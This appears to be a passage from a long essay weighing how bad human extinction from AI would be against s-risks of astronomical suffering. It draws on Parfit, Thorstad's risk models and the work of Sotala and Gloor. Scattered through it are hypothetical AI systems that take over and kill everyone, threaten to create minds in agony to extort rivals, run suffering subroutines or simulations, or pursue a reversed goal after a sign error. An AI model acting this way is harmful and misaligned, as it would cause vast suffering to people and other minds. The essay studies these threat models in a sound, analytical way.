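Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. The researchers replaced his 99 percent death toll with 80 percent to make recovery more believable, which should also have made his answer easier to accept. At 80 percent, someone only has to think the lost future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths to agree with him, but only about one in five members of the public did.

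Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless something prompts them to consider it. The zebra results fit this, as do the British sterilisation results, though the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant among Americans. Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also somewhat more likely to side with Parfit, which the researchers take as a hint that reflection favours his view. However, the reminder mentioned only that survival could lead to a long future, and no version of it mentioned the wars or factory farms such a future might contain. The answers of people who already work on extinction risk can't settle the matter either, because people who find extinction uniquely bad are the most likely to choose that work.

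More recent surveys suggest that the public cares about further losses. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that between 66 and 70 percent of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. Fewer than 10 percent thought it would be good, and the rest chose neither. Americans who rated a list of possible reasons put the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations among the highest, along with the pain of the dying. Many people evidently recognise these losses when they see them on a list, even if they don't think of them when comparing catastrophes.

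### Whether future lives count

Parfit's argument depends on three premises: that the lives of people who may never exist matter morally, that those lives would be good on balance, and that surviving the present danger would lead to a great many of them.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. If an AI kills everyone, our great-grandchildren will never exist, so on this view the lives they would have had don't add to the harm. On an impersonal view, those lives count too, and there could be a lot of them. Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a constant population and lives of 100 years, about 500 trillion people were still to come, which is more than 60,000 for each person alive today.

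Few people think that a couple who decide not to have children have wronged anybody, which supports the person-affecting view. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale. But a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to avoid creating a child who is certain to live in agony, since that child would not otherwise exist. Some philosophers therefore count future misery against an outcome without counting future happiness in its favour. On this approach, however, the future can only be bad or neutral, which makes extinction look attractive.

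Parfit examined a compromise on which extra happy lives add value only up to a limit in any one period, while the badness of extra suffering has no limit. He found a limit on suffering very implausible, because beyond it, more people enduring extreme agony would not be bad at all. But the compromise implies that a large enough population could be worse than none, even if nearly everyone in it lived far better than people do today. Suppose one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. Once the value of the happy lives has reached its limit, each further ten billion people add only one person's misery, and with enough people this misery outweighs the value of all the happy lives.

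Parfit could not accept an implication of this compromise. Because the limit applies to each period separately, the outcome would be very good if people lived spread out over many centuries, but very bad if the same people lived exactly the same lives in one century. He called this the Absurd Conclusion. It is a strong objection to that compromise, but the example also shows that a person can value future lives and still deny that a bigger future is always better.

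Extinction would also defeat the hopes of people who already exist, and that loss matters even if merely possible people don't count. A scientist may have spent decades on a theory she hopes others will finish, and parents may hope for grandchildren. The loss of these hopes makes extinction worse than the deaths alone would make it, but how much worse depends on the people alive now, not on the trillions who might follow.

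### Whether the future would be good on balance

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that the value of human survival cannot be taken for granted, but conclude that a future with humanity would be better in expectation than one without it. One way they consider estimating that value is to add up the welfare of all sentient beings on Earth today and extrapolate. The result depends heavily on animals, because farmed and wild animals vastly outnumber people and many of them have bad lives.

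History gives some grounds for hope. Violence, poverty and disease have declined a good deal since the Enlightenment, and people have come to care about groups they once enslaved or ignored. Technology also helps people get more of what they want, and most people want good lives for themselves and would rather not hurt others.

Much of this progress was for humans, however. Factory farming grew in the same period, mostly because people wanted cheap meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer. Future people might depend on digital minds in the same way. These minds could be extremely numerous, and if they could suffer, they would have no political power to protect themselves. Even for humans, wealth has not reliably brought happiness. The General Social Survey has found little change in Americans' reported happiness since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic.

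An optimist can reply that factory farming is a crude technology that people will drop once they can make meat without animals. A pessimist can point out that people could stop eating factory-farmed meat today and mostly choose not to. They disagree about whether better technology is enough for good outcomes or whether people's values must also change. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, treats the value of preventing extinction as highly uncertain. Some critics also argue that people who care about the far future should put more effort into making it better, for example by reducing s-risks, than into preventing extinction.

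Small differences in judgement can also change the answer. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 60 percent chance of a future worth 100 and a 40 percent chance of one worth −100. The expected value, the sum of each value multiplied by its probability, is 20. Someone who accepts the same facts but gives suffering twice as much weight counts the bad future as −200 and gets an expected value of −20.

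These calculations give extinction a value of zero, which may be wrong too. Wild animals would still live and suffer on Earth, and alien civilisations might use parts of the universe that humans would otherwise have settled. If an AI killed everyone and then created minds that suffered, even someone who expected little good from humanity would have a reason to prevent the takeover.

In the American survey by Schubert and colleagues, participants expected a future about as good as the present or slightly better, and the better they thought it would be, the worse they judged extinction. That reasoning is sensible. History supports a modest expectation that the future will be good for humans, but it provides much less evidence about the animals and digital minds who might outnumber them.

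### Whether survival now secures a long future

The prospect of a wonderful future adds little to the value of preventing extinction if humanity would die out a century later from some other cause. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that, across a wide range of assumptions, pessimism about extinction risk therefore makes prevention less valuable. Many people who think extinction is likely draw the opposite conclusion and give prevention overwhelming importance.

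In his simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value, v, and each century brings the same risk of extinction, r. People enjoy a century's value only if they survive it, so the expected value of the whole future is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20 percent per century, this is only 4v. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is 999v.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survivors gain this century, worth v, and a future after it worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The expected gain is therefore

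(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Cutting this century's extinction risk by a given proportion is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Let v be the value of one more century of human life. If the risk is 20 percent, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points and protects a future worth 5v. If the risk is 2 percent, the same proportional cut raises the chance by only 0.2 points but protects a future worth 50v. Both cuts are worth 0.1v, and even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only v. If people can instead cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the effort is worth less when the risk is higher. A one-point cut is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2 percent, but 0.05v when it is 20 percent.

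Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, it gains 4.5v. A 10 percent cut in the risk of every future century gains about 0.56v. The gain is much larger when the risk is low. With a risk of 0.2 percent and the faster growth, a 10 percent cut gains nearly 50,000v. But few people who campaign about extinction think the risk is that low.

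*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model of how people trade off the present against the future. In the model, extinction risk always makes people more impatient, because it is better to consume early if nobody may be around later. Having children can partly offset the risk of a person's own death, but not the risk of extinction. People who take the danger more seriously may therefore be less willing to make sacrifices now to prevent it.

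In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that other estimates of the value of preventing extinction are too high, partly because they neglect the background risk from other sources and focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period. This matters because, to have an even chance of lasting another million years at constant risk, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction to about 0.007 percent per century.

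The best reply is that the risk may not stay constant. Sagan imagined that a civilisation goes through a "time of perils" between learning how to destroy itself and learning how to avoid doing so. If humanity is in such a period, surviving it could secure a very long future. The table shows the results of Thorstad's model for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, assuming that the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period and then falls.

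| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 percent** | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| **0.1 percent** | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| **0.01 percent** | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The case for making great efforts to reduce extinction risk now depends on the dangerous period being short and the later risk being very low. Someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, should do a great deal to improve the odds. If the same daily risk lasts for a year, they might as well focus on making today pleasant, because they will almost certainly die whatever they do.

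Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safe soon. One is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that even if a country with 5 percent of the world's people came to care about all of humanity, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Another reason comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose growth model implies that richer societies will spend more on safety as extra consumption matters less to them. But Thorstad argues that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. Settling other planets would help with asteroids and volcanoes, but it is hard to see how a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

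*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his argument, considers a possibility he leaves aside, that AI itself will end the dangerous period. People face the danger of nuclear war every year that the weapons exist. Superintelligence may be more like a one-time risk, because if it is impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, it won't kill everyone later. A benign superintelligence in charge of the whole world might also neutralise the other risks. The critique quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't.

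Even modest confidence in lasting safety greatly raises the value of reducing risk now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that risk will fall to 0.01 percent per century after two dangerous centuries, and a 90 percent chance that it will stay at 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v, compared with 0.1v if the risk is certain to stay at 20 percent.

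It is far from certain that there will be only one trial. Several developers could build superintelligences at different times, and each more capable system could be dangerous in a new way. The safety would also have to last, since a return to high risk every few centuries would wipe out most of the gain. An AI powerful enough to keep extinction risk low forever would also be powerful enough to make a cruel regime permanent, so the third premise might come true in a way that made the second false. Thorstad's result shows that a high risk of extinction does not by itself imply astronomical stakes. For AI, though, the time of perils is a serious possibility, and it may be the best reason to think this century's choices matter far more than those of most centuries.

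### What follows for urgency

We can judge extinction to be extremely severe without settling these disputes. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that even if creating happy people has no value, billions of premature deaths would be a vast harm, and fairly small reductions in the risk could be worth a great deal. If acting now would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point more than acting later, it would save 80 million more present lives in expectation, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Equivalence theorists can accept that calculation, and so can most pro-extinctionists, who don't want anyone killed.

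The public's priorities don't fit this calculation well. Coleman and colleagues found that 63 percent of Americans in one sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American estimate of the risk was 5 percent in the next 100 years, while the median answer for how high the risk must be to become the top priority was 30 percent. A 5 percent chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million deaths in expectation. People could still reasonably put healthcare first if they thought governments could do little about extinction, but 92 percent believed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

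In one experiment, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Asking this question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but it didn't change how participants ranked extinction against healthcare or education. Teaching people to calculate expected value didn't change their priorities either. Campaigners who want a pause may therefore gain little by stressing how many lives are at stake.

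Equivalence and further-loss theorists would also prioritize different disasters. On an equivalence view, an AI-designed pandemic that killed 99 percent of people would be nearly as bad as one that killed everyone, so preventing it would be nearly as urgent. On a further-loss view like Parfit's, it makes sense to concentrate on dangers that could kill everyone, even if other catastrophes are much more likely.

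Thorstad's model also shows how much two people can disagree about the value of reducing extinction risk, even when both count future lives. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth gains 0.02v in this century alone. If the risk stays constant, counting later centuries raises the total gain to 0.1v, or five times as much. If the risk instead falls to 0.01 percent per century after two dangerous centuries, the total is 160v, or 8,000 times as much. The stakes are astronomical only in the second case, and only if the future is also good.

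How bad extinction would be affects how much harm from a pause is acceptable. Someone who counts only present people has to weigh the lives a pause might save against the lives that might be lost, for example because new medicines are delayed. If the stakes are astronomical, those losses matter very little by comparison, and Bostrom has argued that even a very long delay would be worth accepting for a tiny gain in safety. But larger stakes don't mean there is less time left to act.

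## How bad the worst suffering could be

When Rubin, Buehler and Halpern asked seriously ill hospital patients about states they might end up in, most rated incontinence, needing a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, take this as a sign that a civilisation could also suffer a fate worse than extinction. The patients were judging these states in advance, and people may cope better than they expect. But some people in terrible conditions do choose euthanasia where it is legal.

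### Two definitions of s-risk

Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as one whose outcome would involve terrible suffering in quantities "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses almost the same definition. The 2019 revision of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Gloor, instead defines an s-risk as a risk of an event that would cause a significant amount of suffering relative to all the suffering people should expect in the future. It counts only future suffering that intelligent life from Earth may be able to influence.

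Suppose all the suffering in Earth's history amounts to 1 unit. The two definitions then disagree about both of these invented cases.

| Event | Expected future suffering | Older definition | Newer definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A rare, agonising illness in a happy galactic civilisation causes 50 units** | 100,000 units | S-risk | Not an s-risk, because it is only 0.05 percent of what people should expect |
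| **A cruel regime that never leaves Earth causes 0.5 units** | 1 unit | Not an s-risk | S-risk, because it is half of what people should expect |

The older definition can make a wonderful galactic civilisation sound like a disaster to prevent because a few of its members fall ill. The newer one reserves the term for events that should matter a good deal to anyone trying to reduce future suffering, but what counts as an s-risk then depends on how much future suffering we expect. If researchers discovered a likely route to something far worse, expected future suffering would rise, and the cruel regime would stop being an s-risk even though it would be just as cruel. A fixed threshold is easier to use when comparing s-risks with extinction.

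Neither definition requires suffering to outweigh happiness. Althaus and Gloor count an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings as an s-risk even in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, the same proportion as in Parfit's example of the disease. For Sotala and Gloor, whether miserable lives outnumber happy ones, at some point in time or across the whole of history, is a separate question. A classical utilitarian might accept a terrible century in exchange for many happy ones, but would always want to prevent a history that contains more misery than happiness overall.

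### Suffering as a by-product

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* calls suffering "incidental" when somebody causes it while pursuing another aim. Slavery and factory farming are examples, and an AI system, or people using one, might treat digital minds similarly.

Sotala and Gloor think pain may be the simplest way to guide an animal's behaviour, since evolution arrived at it. A superintelligence that needed billions of robots or programs as workers might build them to feel pain if that made them work well. Researchers call such minds suffering subroutines. Humans evolved empathy because they had to get along with each other, but an AI without rivals would have no such need. Its workers might not even have pleasures to make up for the pain. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has suggested that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running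 away, while joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that already supplied its workers with everything the job required might therefore have no use for joy, though fear might still be useful to it.

An AI might also simulate conscious beings to learn from them, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". It could put detailed copies of humans into all sorts of situations to study their psychology, then delete them. It could rerun the evolution of life to estimate how often intelligent aliens appear, which would repeat hundreds of millions of years of predation and disease. Removing the pain would take effort and might spoil the results. People who value untouched nature could cause suffering on a similar scale without digital minds, by spreading wildlife to other planets.

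Even a superintelligence with benevolent goals could cause such suffering. Bostrom has estimated that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling space. Sotala and Gloor point out that a superintelligence with the goal of maximising happiness, if it took this figure literally, might send out robots that suffer because painless ones would take longer to design.

A lot depends on whether minds that feel no pain would work as well as minds that do. Bostrom worries that anxious or unhappy workers could be the most productive, whereas the economist Robin Hanson expects digital copies of human brains to work nearly all the time and still be generally happy. The philosopher David Pearce thinks minds could run on "gradients of bliss", with less pleasure taking the place of pain. If such minds were cheap, even a slight concern for suffering would prevent most of it, but the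 history of farming suggests that slight concern achieves little when treating animals well is expensive.

### Suffering inflicted on purpose

Few people want others to suffer for its own sake, but threatening to cause suffering can be useful to someone who is indifferent to it. Suppose two AI systems want the same region of space, and only one of them minds suffering. The indifferent system can threaten to create a billion minds in agony unless its rival withdraws. If the rival doubts the threat or has committed itself never to give in, the indifferent system may carry it out so that others believe its next threat. Both systems would have done better to reach a deal, but according to the guide, the same is true of the sides in most human wars, and the well-studied causes of war could also apply to AI systems.

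Sotala and Gloor warn against giving an AI the simple goal of reducing suffering as a seemingly safe fallback in case its main goals fail. Because the AI would care about suffering, other superintelligences could create it, or threaten to, in order to control the AI.

Some people enjoy cruelty. Psychologists find that sadism tends to go together with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so the people who would most like to hurt others may also be unusually good at gaining power. Public cruelty has also been popular entertainment, as in the Roman arena. Sotala and Gloor imagine games in which players kill thousands of characters who can feel it. They also consider a superintelligence whose creators tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy to run without rules. If only one person in a million used theirs for torture, there would be about 8,000 such places.

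Retribution is a much more common motive than sadism. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them. A ruler with advanced technology could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to punish them. AI systems might learn the same attitude because their training rewarded spite or because they imitated vengeful people. The guide cites hostile outbursts by Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as an early, harmless example.

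### Near misses

An AI with a randomly chosen goal would probably have no interest in suffering, and would cause it only when that served its goal. But an almost aligned AI would care a great deal about minds and how they feel, so a small error in its values could do enormous harm. Researchers call this a near miss, and Sotala and Gloor use Bostrom's term "flawed realization".

The simplest error would be a reversed sign. If a system is designed to maximise V, a measure of everything humans value, a single mistake could make it maximise −V instead. OpenAI had a low-stakes accident of this kind in 2019. It was training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as possible.

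Subtler errors could keep people alive in terrible conditions. An AI that valued life but didn't understand what makes it bearable might preserve billions of people who would rather die. An AI with a faulty theory of happiness might fill space with minds it wrongly classified as happy. An AI could also put propriety ahead of relieving pain if it gave too much weight to certain views from human history. Some people in Victorian London, for example, opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because the drugs might cause "lascivious" dreams.

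Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not make it pursue anything people consider worse than death. This would also deprive a rival of the information needed for extortion.

Near misses complicate the case for alignment research, since progress that falls just short could turn an indifferent AI into one with a harmful interest in minds. In 2017 Sotala and Gloor recommended general alignment work, reasoning that most humans don't want others to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later guide says such work is unlikely to reliably reduce s-risks, because near misses and AIs that obey cruel people could cancel the benefit. Nobody has shown how wide the range of near misses is. Researchers might pass through it quickly or spend years in it without knowing.

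### How likely these outcomes are compared with extinction

Most of these routes are open to humans as well as AI systems, and whether human or AI control makes them more likely is a separate question. Estimates of their overall probability are vague. Sotala and Gloor call s-risks comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, but give no number for either probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and a note acknowledges the lack of a case for thinking s-risks are highly probable.

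These statements come from the same small research community and may conflict less than they seem to. Sotala and Gloor's definition includes a mostly happy galaxy in which one being in ten billion is in agony. That is much more plausible than a galaxy of torture chambers, which is closer to what the guide means by the worst cases.

Althaus and Gloor argue that people underestimate s-risks because they judge each scenario separately. Ten independent routes to astronomical suffering, each with a probability of 1 percent, would together give a 9.6 percent chance that at least one occurs. But the routes are not independent. Several of them require digital minds that can suffer, for example, and if such minds are impossible, none of those routes can occur. If there is a 2 percent chance that such minds are possible, the combined probability of all the routes that depend on them is at most 2 percent.

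Evolution is some evidence that an indifferent process can produce huge amounts of suffering, since it filled the world with animals that starve and get eaten. But nobody has ever observed an s-risk, and most intelligent beings have goals that suffering doesn't serve. A person could reasonably put the probability of the worst cases anywhere from several percent to far below one in a million, so how much they matter depends heavily on their severity.

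### Why extreme cases could dominate

An AI that killed everyone could cause at most about eight billion deaths, the number of people now alive. Suffering has no such natural limit, because a captor can prolong it and advanced technology might create states worse than any biological brain can now experience. There could also be many times more victims than people alive today. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds.

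But if future lives count, extinction can also cause an astronomical loss. Suppose that without a disaster the future would be worth 100. Extinction reduces this to 0, a loss of 100. An equally large future full of misery is worth −100 to someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. The loss is then 200, only twice that from extinction, so for this person extinction is still the greater expected loss if it is more than twice as likely. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight values the miserable future at −1,000, so the loss is 1,100, or 11 times that from extinction. For someone who sees no value in creating happy people, the loss from extinction is limited to the lives of people now alive and perhaps their hopes, but the miserable future is still just as bad.

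The guide makes a further argument for concentrating on worst cases even among futures that contain suffering. Three invented futures show how it works.

| Future | Probability | Suffering if it happens | Contribution to expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | 90 percent | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Bad** | 9.9 percent | 100 | 9.9 |
| **Worst** | 0.1 percent | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The worst future accounts for about 99 percent of the expected suffering, even though it almost certainly won't happen. Cutting its probability by a tenth removes 100 units of expected suffering, more than a hundred times as much as making the typical future painless would.

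Later generations may have both the means and the wish to abolish disease and poverty, which is also a reason to leave familiar kinds of suffering to them. If so, that work is less time-sensitive than stopping an AI from locking in goals that allow vast suffering. People with a disease today might answer that they can't wait for richer descendants, and the guide itself expresses doubt that future people will care enough about wild animals.

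Extreme cases may dominate expected happiness as well. Althaus and Gloor accept that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering in expectation, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They add that most of this happiness comes from a few unlikely but wonderful futures, so the median future is less likely to be good. Some effective altruists have told them they expect a million times more happiness than suffering. Althaus and Gloor think this is far too confident, given how little anyone knows about the distant future.

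The researcher Carl Shulman has given one reason for such optimism. An advanced civilisation might devote some of its matter to producing as much pleasure, or as much pain, as possible per unit of energy. If both took about the same resources to produce, even a weak preference for pleasure would result in far more pleasure than pain overall. But this argument concerns only the balance between the two, and a civilisation that produced a thousand times more bliss than agony could still contain more agony than Earth ever has.

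### Digital minds and speculative numbers

The most extreme estimates nearly all depend on minds that run on computers. The guide calls it philosophically controversial whether such minds could suffer. On Metzinger's account, a being needs a conscious model of itself to suffer, and Sotala and Gloor accept that narrow requirements like this would make suffering subroutines less common. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) ranks AI suffering as the most significant risk in its framework, but mostly limits it to cases where AI is conscious, including those where people wrongly believe it isn't and so nobody would be trying to help. Metzinger proposed a moratorium on artificial consciousness because of this kind of uncertainty.

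If computers can't suffer, s-risks are smaller but still exist. Settlers could spread wild animals or intensive farming to other planets. If a tyrant tortured everyone alive today for a century, the total suffering might be less than all the animals in Earth's history have endured, so it might not count as an s-risk under the older definition. Most people would still consider it worse than extinction.

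An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, argued for caring about even a remote possibility of AI suffering. This expert put the chance that AI systems can suffer at 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, but thought that if they can, developers might cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming ever. At those odds, the expected harm would equal that of all factory farming so far if the suffering were a million times worse, and a thousandth of that if it were a thousand times worse.

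The main difficulty with arguments from extreme severity is that neither figure is a measurement. If someone imagines a thousand times as many victims and leaves the probability unchanged, the expected harm rises a thousandfold without any new evidence. The probability should fall as the story becomes more extreme, but people have no practice in judging how fast. In the table of three futures, lowering the probability of the worst from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces its contribution to expected harm from 1,000 to 0.001, and the ordinary bad future becomes the main concern. Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities altogether.

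The argument is strongest for cases with a known mechanism and at least a rough precedent, such as the spread of farming or the abuse of workers who have no rights. It gets weaker the more it relies on unknown kinds of minds in numbers estimated from physics alone. Even so, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe this large is not negligible, and it would be hard to defend great confidence that the true chance is much lower.

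### Extra weight and absolute priority

People who take s-risks seriously disagree about how to weigh suffering against happiness. Some give suffering extra weight but think enough happiness can still make up for it. Others give it lexical priority, which means no amount of happiness can justify an increase in suffering, or at least in the worst kind. The guide suggests comparing people by the trades they would accept. Someone who would allow one more case of kidney stones in return for a thousand more experiences of falling in love is less focused on suffering than someone who would refuse.

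In Althaus and Gloor's example, happy beings outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one. If each unhappy life is as bad as each happy life is good, someone who gives suffering a hundred times as much weight as happiness still thinks this future is wonderful. An empty universe becomes preferable only when that weight exceeds ten billion. If some kinds of suffering have lexical priority, the ratio makes no difference, and the empty universe is better even if only one being suffers in that way.

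Suppose a policy would certainly prevent extinction but would raise the chance of one extra case of torture by one in a trillion. Anyone who merely gives suffering extra weight would readily accept it. A strict believer in lexical priority would have to refuse unless the policy also reduced torture somewhere else. Since nearly every decision slightly changes the chance of extreme suffering, other values would hardly ever affect the choice under lexical priority. As the guide notes, s-risks can be a high priority on many moral views, including some that reject lexical priority. In the earlier figures, a weight of ten was enough to make the miserable future 11 times as bad as extinction.

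### The world destruction objection

Negative utilitarianism holds that minimising suffering is the only duty. One objection is that it would require painlessly killing everyone. The possibility of s-risks strengthens this objection, because destroying the world now would also prevent all the suffering that might follow.

Knutsson and Vinding reply that total utilitarianism has the same problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose present and future people would have a total welfare of 100, and that someone could kill them all, causing suffering worth −50, and replace them with beings whose welfare would be 300. The new total would be 250, which is more than 100, so a classical utilitarian who looks only at the total should approve of the killing. If such a conclusion refutes one theory, it refutes both. If classical utilitarians can avoid it, for instance by arguing that a policy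 of mass murder would go wrong in practice, negative utilitarians can usually make the same argument.

The reply works well against a critic who holds the rival theory, but not against people who believe in a right not to be killed, because they can reject both theories. Negative utilitarianism would also be easier to act on than the rival theory, because destroying a world takes less skill than replacing it with a better one. The most secure answer is to give up the idea that minimising suffering is the only duty.

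Organisations that work on s-risks have made commitments that weigh against destruction. In its article on astronomical suffering, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks people who share its priorities to complement efforts to secure humanity's survival "rather than fighting" them. Its reasons are that other values often have their own legitimacy, and that optimists and pessimists about the future can both achieve more by cooperating. The center's guide gives the example of two groups that cancel out each other's work by lobbying for and against space exploration. It also warns that people who try to minimise suffering at any cost, using a flawed picture of the world, may do great harm.

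If someone could be certain of killing everyone, the gains from cooperation would give them little reason to hold back, because nobody would be left to retaliate. Respect for other people's wish to live would still forbid it. In practice nobody has that certainty, and a failed attempt could leave survivors in a more violent world with a greater risk of cruelty. For anyone who accepts these commitments, concern about s-risks is a reason to improve the future and does not justify ending it.

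### Whether suffering would move leaders

The online essay *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* urges people who warn about AI to talk less about death and more about torment. It makes a moral claim and a claim about persuasion, and either could be true without the other. It also concedes that suffering is less likely than extinction.

The moral claim is that some acts are never acceptable, and that a rule against building AI systems able to cause sustained human suffering belongs with the bans on torture and biological weapons. As worded, the rule is too broad, because it could prohibit any system capable of running a prison or an army. It also leaves out animals and digital minds, who would be the main victims in most of the cases that Sotala and Gloor describe. The essay's narrower rules are more useful. They require developers to build systems that people can stop and correct, and that cannot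 use pain or fear to control anyone. Regulators could test for much of this today, and it would be worth doing even if no s-risk ever came about.

The essay observes that warnings of extinction from the heads of AI companies have not slowed the AI race. It suggests that leaders see the power to kill everyone as a weapon they must get before their rivals do, but that nobody would want a machine that tortures their children. Fear of hell led medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals and join crusades. Dante's *Inferno* still attracts readers, and so does Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who knew of it and didn't help create it.

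Self-interest could also favour slowing down. Suppose an ageing executive thinks that racing ahead offers a 50 percent chance of a much longer life, worth 100, and a 50 percent chance of dying soon, as they would have anyway, worth 0. The gamble has an expected value of 50. If 10 percentage points of that chance of death are replaced by a chance of endless torture, worth −1,000, the expected value falls to −50. The executive would then have a good reason to slow down, but only if they believed the 10 percent estimate.

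Commenters on the essay doubted that the prospect of extreme suffering would move leaders. One found it hard to accept that people ignore warnings about AI because the death of their children and grandchildren doesn't sound bad enough. Another thought that s-risks are more speculative than extinction and that talk of hell would make the subject sound religious. The essay's author replied that a religious tone might help with the Trump administration. The historical examples don't settle the question either, because the nobles already believed in hell before anyone asked them for money, and someone can be fascinated by Dante without changing how they live.

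No experiment appears to have tested whether suffering moves political or business leaders more than extinction does. The nearest evidence is about the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and had them pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst, which fits the essay's complaint about extinction warnings. Astronomical suffering wasn't one of the themes, but the researchers' explanation suggests that messages about it might also do badly. They think existential risk fails partly because it is abstract and remote from personal experience, and most s-risks are even more so. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*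 likewise reports that people worry more about AI's immediate risks than about a future in which it threatens humanity.

Extinction warnings persuade some audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event about a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligence. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. The respondents had chosen to attend, so the result may not apply to people who would not have, and it is even less likely to apply to presidents.

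In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal focus groups. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and both groups found catastrophic risks much more believable. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not explain the whole change. Still, participants seem to have needed a real event more than a worse hypothetical outcome.

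Campaigners who want to talk about s-risks have no comparable event to cite. The essay proposes factory farming as the example leaders already understand, since it shows how a system built for efficiency can cause terrible suffering without malice. It illustrates the mechanism well, but leaders have known about factory farming for decades and most have done little to stop it.

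## Whether AI control or human control carries the worse risks

Factory farming happens entirely under human control, so keeping control of AI wouldn't by itself prevent cruelty on a vast scale. Vinding claims that the worst human-controlled and AI-controlled outcomes are about equally urgent to prevent, but he defends this in only a few sentences and gives no figure for the size of either danger.

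### What equal urgency would take

How urgent it is to prevent one kind of outcome depends on how likely that kind of control is, how many of the resulting futures would be worst cases, how bad those would be, and how much more people can do about them now than later. Multiplying these gives the urgency:

Urgency = chance of that kind of control × share that are worst cases × severity × extra proportion of the risk removed by acting now

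This is the earlier formula for urgency with the risk reduction split into its parts. The figures below are invented.

| | Chance of this kind of control | Share that are worst cases | Severity | Extra proportion removed | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-controlled** | 30 percent | 5 percent | 100 | 10 percent | 0.15 |
| **Human-controlled, first guess** | 70 percent | 2 percent | 100 | 10 percent | 0.14 |
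| **Human-controlled, second guess** | 70 percent | 0.2 percent | 100 | 10 percent | 0.014 |
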